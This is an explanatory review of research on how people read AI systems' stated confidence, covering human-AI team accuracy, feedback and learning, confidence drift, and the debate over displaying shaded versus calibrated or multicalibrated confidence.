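Most chatbots don't display a confidence score, so users have to judge how reliable an answer is from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people do this. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers separately calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered hard multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia.

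In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models ranked their own answers fairly well, but little of that information reached the reader. People also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy.

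The other 179 people read altered explanations. The researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence, and to do so at three different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version contained only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

People gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was right when the model said it was less sure, so they understood the wording. But they also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones any better (the AUROC was 0.54 for the long version and 0.57 for the shortest).

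To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. If the model had 30% confidence in an answer, they might keep the ratings from people who had read "I am not sure" and discard those from people who had read "I am sure". For all three models, people in the remaining ratings were better calibrated and better at picking out the wrong answers. This is a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. People who used such a model might learn to pay more attention to its wording.

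But matched wording did not improve people's own answers. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. The archivist has an advantage over them because she can check the original letter.

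These models are old, but readers' habits probably change more slowly than the models do. Factors other than wording also mislead readers. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people attribute too much confidence to AI systems, partly because of their existing beliefs about AI and partly because of how fast the systems decide. Telling people how accurate the system is overall can prevent this.

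### A less accurate adviser that helps more

A numerical confidence rating is less ambiguous than "somewhat sure", but it can still be useless. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that an adviser's confidence improves joint decisions only if it discriminates well between the adviser's right and wrong answers. They draw on a 2010 experiment in which pairs of people judged which of two displays contained a slightly stronger pattern, and talked when they disagreed. When the two had similar ability, they did better together than the better of them did alone, apparently by sharing how confident they were. When one was much better than the other, they did worse together than the better one did alone.

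Lee and colleagues therefore want AI systems to report how well their confidence has distinguished right answers from wrong ones in the past, perhaps on a scale like a thermometer. Their paper argues for this without new data, and they say researchers still need to test whether people would understand such a scale.

Li and Steyvers derived an inversion in which the less accurate adviser makes the better team. It is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose a person gets 55 out of 100 questions right alone. One adviser gets 66 right, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so she does best to follow it every time and score 66. A second adviser gets only 55 right but is confident on exactly those 55. She can follow it on those questions and answer the other 45 herself. If she gets 55% of the 45 right, she adds about 25 correct answers and scores about 80.

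Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. Each person then saw the answer and confidence of one of five advisers, and could change their own answer. The last column applies the earlier formula for team accuracy to each group's own accuracy before advice.

| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's AUROC | People alone | People with advice | Formula |
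|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The adviser that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four advisers that were right 66% of the time. People's results were also close to what the formula predicts, which assumes that they use the advisers' stated confidence perfectly.

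The conditions were favourable, though. Participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn what the adviser's confidence meant. The adviser's AUROC of 0.99 is also far above the 0.70 to 0.85 typical of language models on factual questions. When the adviser's AUROC was 0.76, people did only 3 points better than the adviser alone.

### When a person and a machine beat both

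Earlier experiments were less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23), so they failed the National Academies committee's test of a good team.

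The result depended heavily on which partner was better. When people outperformed the AI system, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks that one research group ran with the same set-up show this pattern.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
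| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Someone who knows birds can tell when the machine has confused two species. But someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the machine.

Human–AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone on decisions among a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and somewhat better on creative work such as writing (*g* = 0.19). The gain on creative work could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of work was statistically significant.

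Displaying the machine's confidence made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that researchers put less emphasis on it. That advice goes too far, because the analysis grouped experiments by whether they displayed a confidence score, so Machine A's constant 80% would count the same as Machine B's much more useful scores. In the dots experiment, all five groups saw a confidence score, but the gain over the better partner ranged from 1 to 21 points.

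Many of the experiments also gave people no way to learn when the machine was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did worse (*g* = −0.17), although both estimates are compatible with no effect.

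The difference was larger when the AI system explained its advice. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 when people got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. A persuasive explanation may do harm if the reader never finds out that it was wrong. But none of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

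### Learning to read a miscalibrated machine

Feedback may let people mentally adjust for errors in a machine's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people and another dots task. This time the colours were equally common, so the adviser's confidence was the only clue to whether it was "right". After each of 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged the adviser correctly. The adviser was right half the time, and each person saw one of four kinds of confidence.

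| Adviser's confidence | Best rule | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Believe it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Believe it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Believe it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people were as good at judging the overconfident adviser as the standard one. In effect, they had built the table of past results that the team needed for Machine B. The reversed scale was much harder to learn. About 44% of the people who saw it never did, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

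Until people learn how far to trust a machine's stated confidence, an overconfident machine can mislead them. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), participants who saw an AI helper's confidence were more likely to follow its wrong advice when the helper was overconfident, and less likely to follow it when the confidence was calibrated.

Outside the laboratory, people can take much longer to learn how far to trust a machine's stated confidence, so calibration matters most where feedback is late or rare. A radiologist who dismisses a warning from the software may wait a year or more to find out whether the patient had cancer, and by then the clinic may have installed a new version.

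### When people's own confidence shifts

A good decision also depends on how sure the person is of her own answer, and the machine can change how sure she is. Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI system and another 40 alone, and gave their confidence each time. The system was right on 80% of its questions, with an average confidence of 80%, while people working alone were right on about 64%.

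While people worked with the system, their average confidence in their own answers moved towards the system's. Some of the shift remained when they went back to working alone. The shift happened even when they only watched the system decide, and their accuracy didn't change. Feedback after each question weakened the shift, and by the final stage the confidence of people who received it no longer differed significantly from its starting level.

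The shift was harmful for most participants. During the stage with the AI system, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the system, so moving towards its confidence made them more overconfident. Suppose a team always uses the answer of its more confident member. A person who is right 64% of the time starts out 75% sure, and the system is right 80% of the time and 80% sure, so the team uses the system's answer. If the person's confidence rises to 82%, the team uses her answer instead, and its accuracy on those questions falls from 80% to 64%.

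In the group that worked under this rule, people whose confidence was less well calibrated were in less accurate teams. That doesn't prove that the drift made the teams less accurate, since people who are bad at the task tend to be badly calibrated anyway. No group answered all 120 questions without the system, so practice may explain part of the rise in confidence. The researchers point out that some people who had been more confident than the system became less confident, which a general rise can't explain. But unusually high scores often fall on a second measurement, which could explain the drop.

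*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found something similar with generative AI. Advice raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI, but they did little to check the advice. A simple precaution is to have people record their answer and confidence before they see the machine's, as the breast-screening software does by delaying its warnings. This protects the case at hand, but people in the experiment by Li and colleagues always answered first, and their confidence still drifted over later questions.

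### Whether to shade the number

If people misread an accurate confidence score, a designer could display an inaccurate one that leads them to a better decision. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made an early case for this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They used thousands of interactions to train a model of how people respond to advice, then used it to choose which confidence to display. Across four tasks, making the AI system look more confident than it was could improve the accuracy of people's final answers.

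Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, base their correction on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. The perceived probability *w* depends on the stated probability *p*:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

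With γ = 0.71, a value that earlier research fitted to Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The system should therefore display 90% to convey 79%.

In one of the two experiments, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Their decisions followed the forecasts more closely with the correction than with calibration alone. Their stated trust in the system didn't change, and it had barely changed with the robots' reports either.

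However, people can follow a forecast closely and still decide badly. Whether to cancel a picnic at a 40% chance of rain depends on how much someone minds getting wet, so the experiment can't show that the correction led to better choices. Stretching the displayed numbers towards 0% and 100% could also strengthen the correlation by itself.

Shading can help one person and harm another. Suppose a system is right on 79% of cases of a certain kind, and two people each follow it whenever its confidence seems higher than their own accuracy. The first is right 75% of the time and perceives probabilities as the formula predicts. The second is right 85% of the time and takes the system's stated confidence at face value.

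| Displayed confidence | First person perceives | First person's result | Second person perceives | Second person's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% (accurate) | 67% | Ignores it, 75% right | 79% | Ignores it, 85% right |
| 90% (shaded) | 79% | Follows it, 79% right | 90% | Follows it, 79% right |

The first person gains 4 points from the shaded number and the second loses 6. The first may also come to resemble the second. People in *Learning to Trust* had largely corrected for an overconfident adviser after 50 trials, so a person who gets regular feedback would probably learn that "90%" means 79%. The shading would then stop working, and if the designer exaggerated further, the same thing would happen again.

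Different goals can also call for opposite changes to the confidence an AI system states. Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident people a system with lower confidence, to bring their own confidence down. But lower stated confidence would make those people less likely to follow the system when it is right.

People disagree about whether shading is honest because they disagree about what a stated probability is for. A defender of shading can argue that the listener's belief is what counts, and that the first person in the table ends up with a truer belief after reading 90% than after reading 79%. This is a serious argument when the message is private and the designer has measured the reader's habits. But other people and programs use the number too. A hospital that audits its records will find that cases marked "90%" succeed only 79% of the time, and a second program that reads the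 number won't interpret it as a person would. A company that wants people to use its product more also has a motive to shade upwards, and users would find it hard to tell a helpful exaggeration from a self-serving one.

A designer can often get the benefit without the false number. The screen could show "79% likely to be right, compared with 75% for you on cases like this". The first person would then have a reason to follow the advice, and the second, whose own figure would be higher than 79%, would have a reason not to.

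Another honest approach is to adapt the machine's stated confidence to what the person knows. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) show that ordinary calibration can leave even a rational person unable to make the best decisions, and that aligning the machine's confidence with the person's own avoids this. One way to align the two is multicalibration, which here means making the machine's confidence accurate separately for the cases the person feels sure about and those she doubts.

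Suppose a program gives each of 200 loan applicants a 70% chance of repaying, and 140 of them repay. The loan officer had felt sure about 100 of them, of whom 90 repaid, and had doubted the other 100, of whom 50 repaid. The 70% is calibrated overall but wrong for both groups. A multicalibrated program would take her view as an input and then display 90% for the applicants she felt sure about and 50% for those she doubted. These numbers match each group's repayment rate and include information that she had and the first program lacked.

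*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) studied 703 people who played an online card game with an AI system's help. People made better decisions when the system's confidence was more closely aligned with their own, and adjusting the system's confidence by multicalibration improved both the alignment and the decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes it easier to learn the best way to use the system's confidence.

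The program needs enough past cases that record the officer's confidence, and those records can go out of date. If her confidence drifts towards the program's, she may start to feel sure about applicants she would once have doubted. Fewer than 90% of the applicants she feels sure about will then repay, and the program will be overconfident about them until someone recalibrates it.
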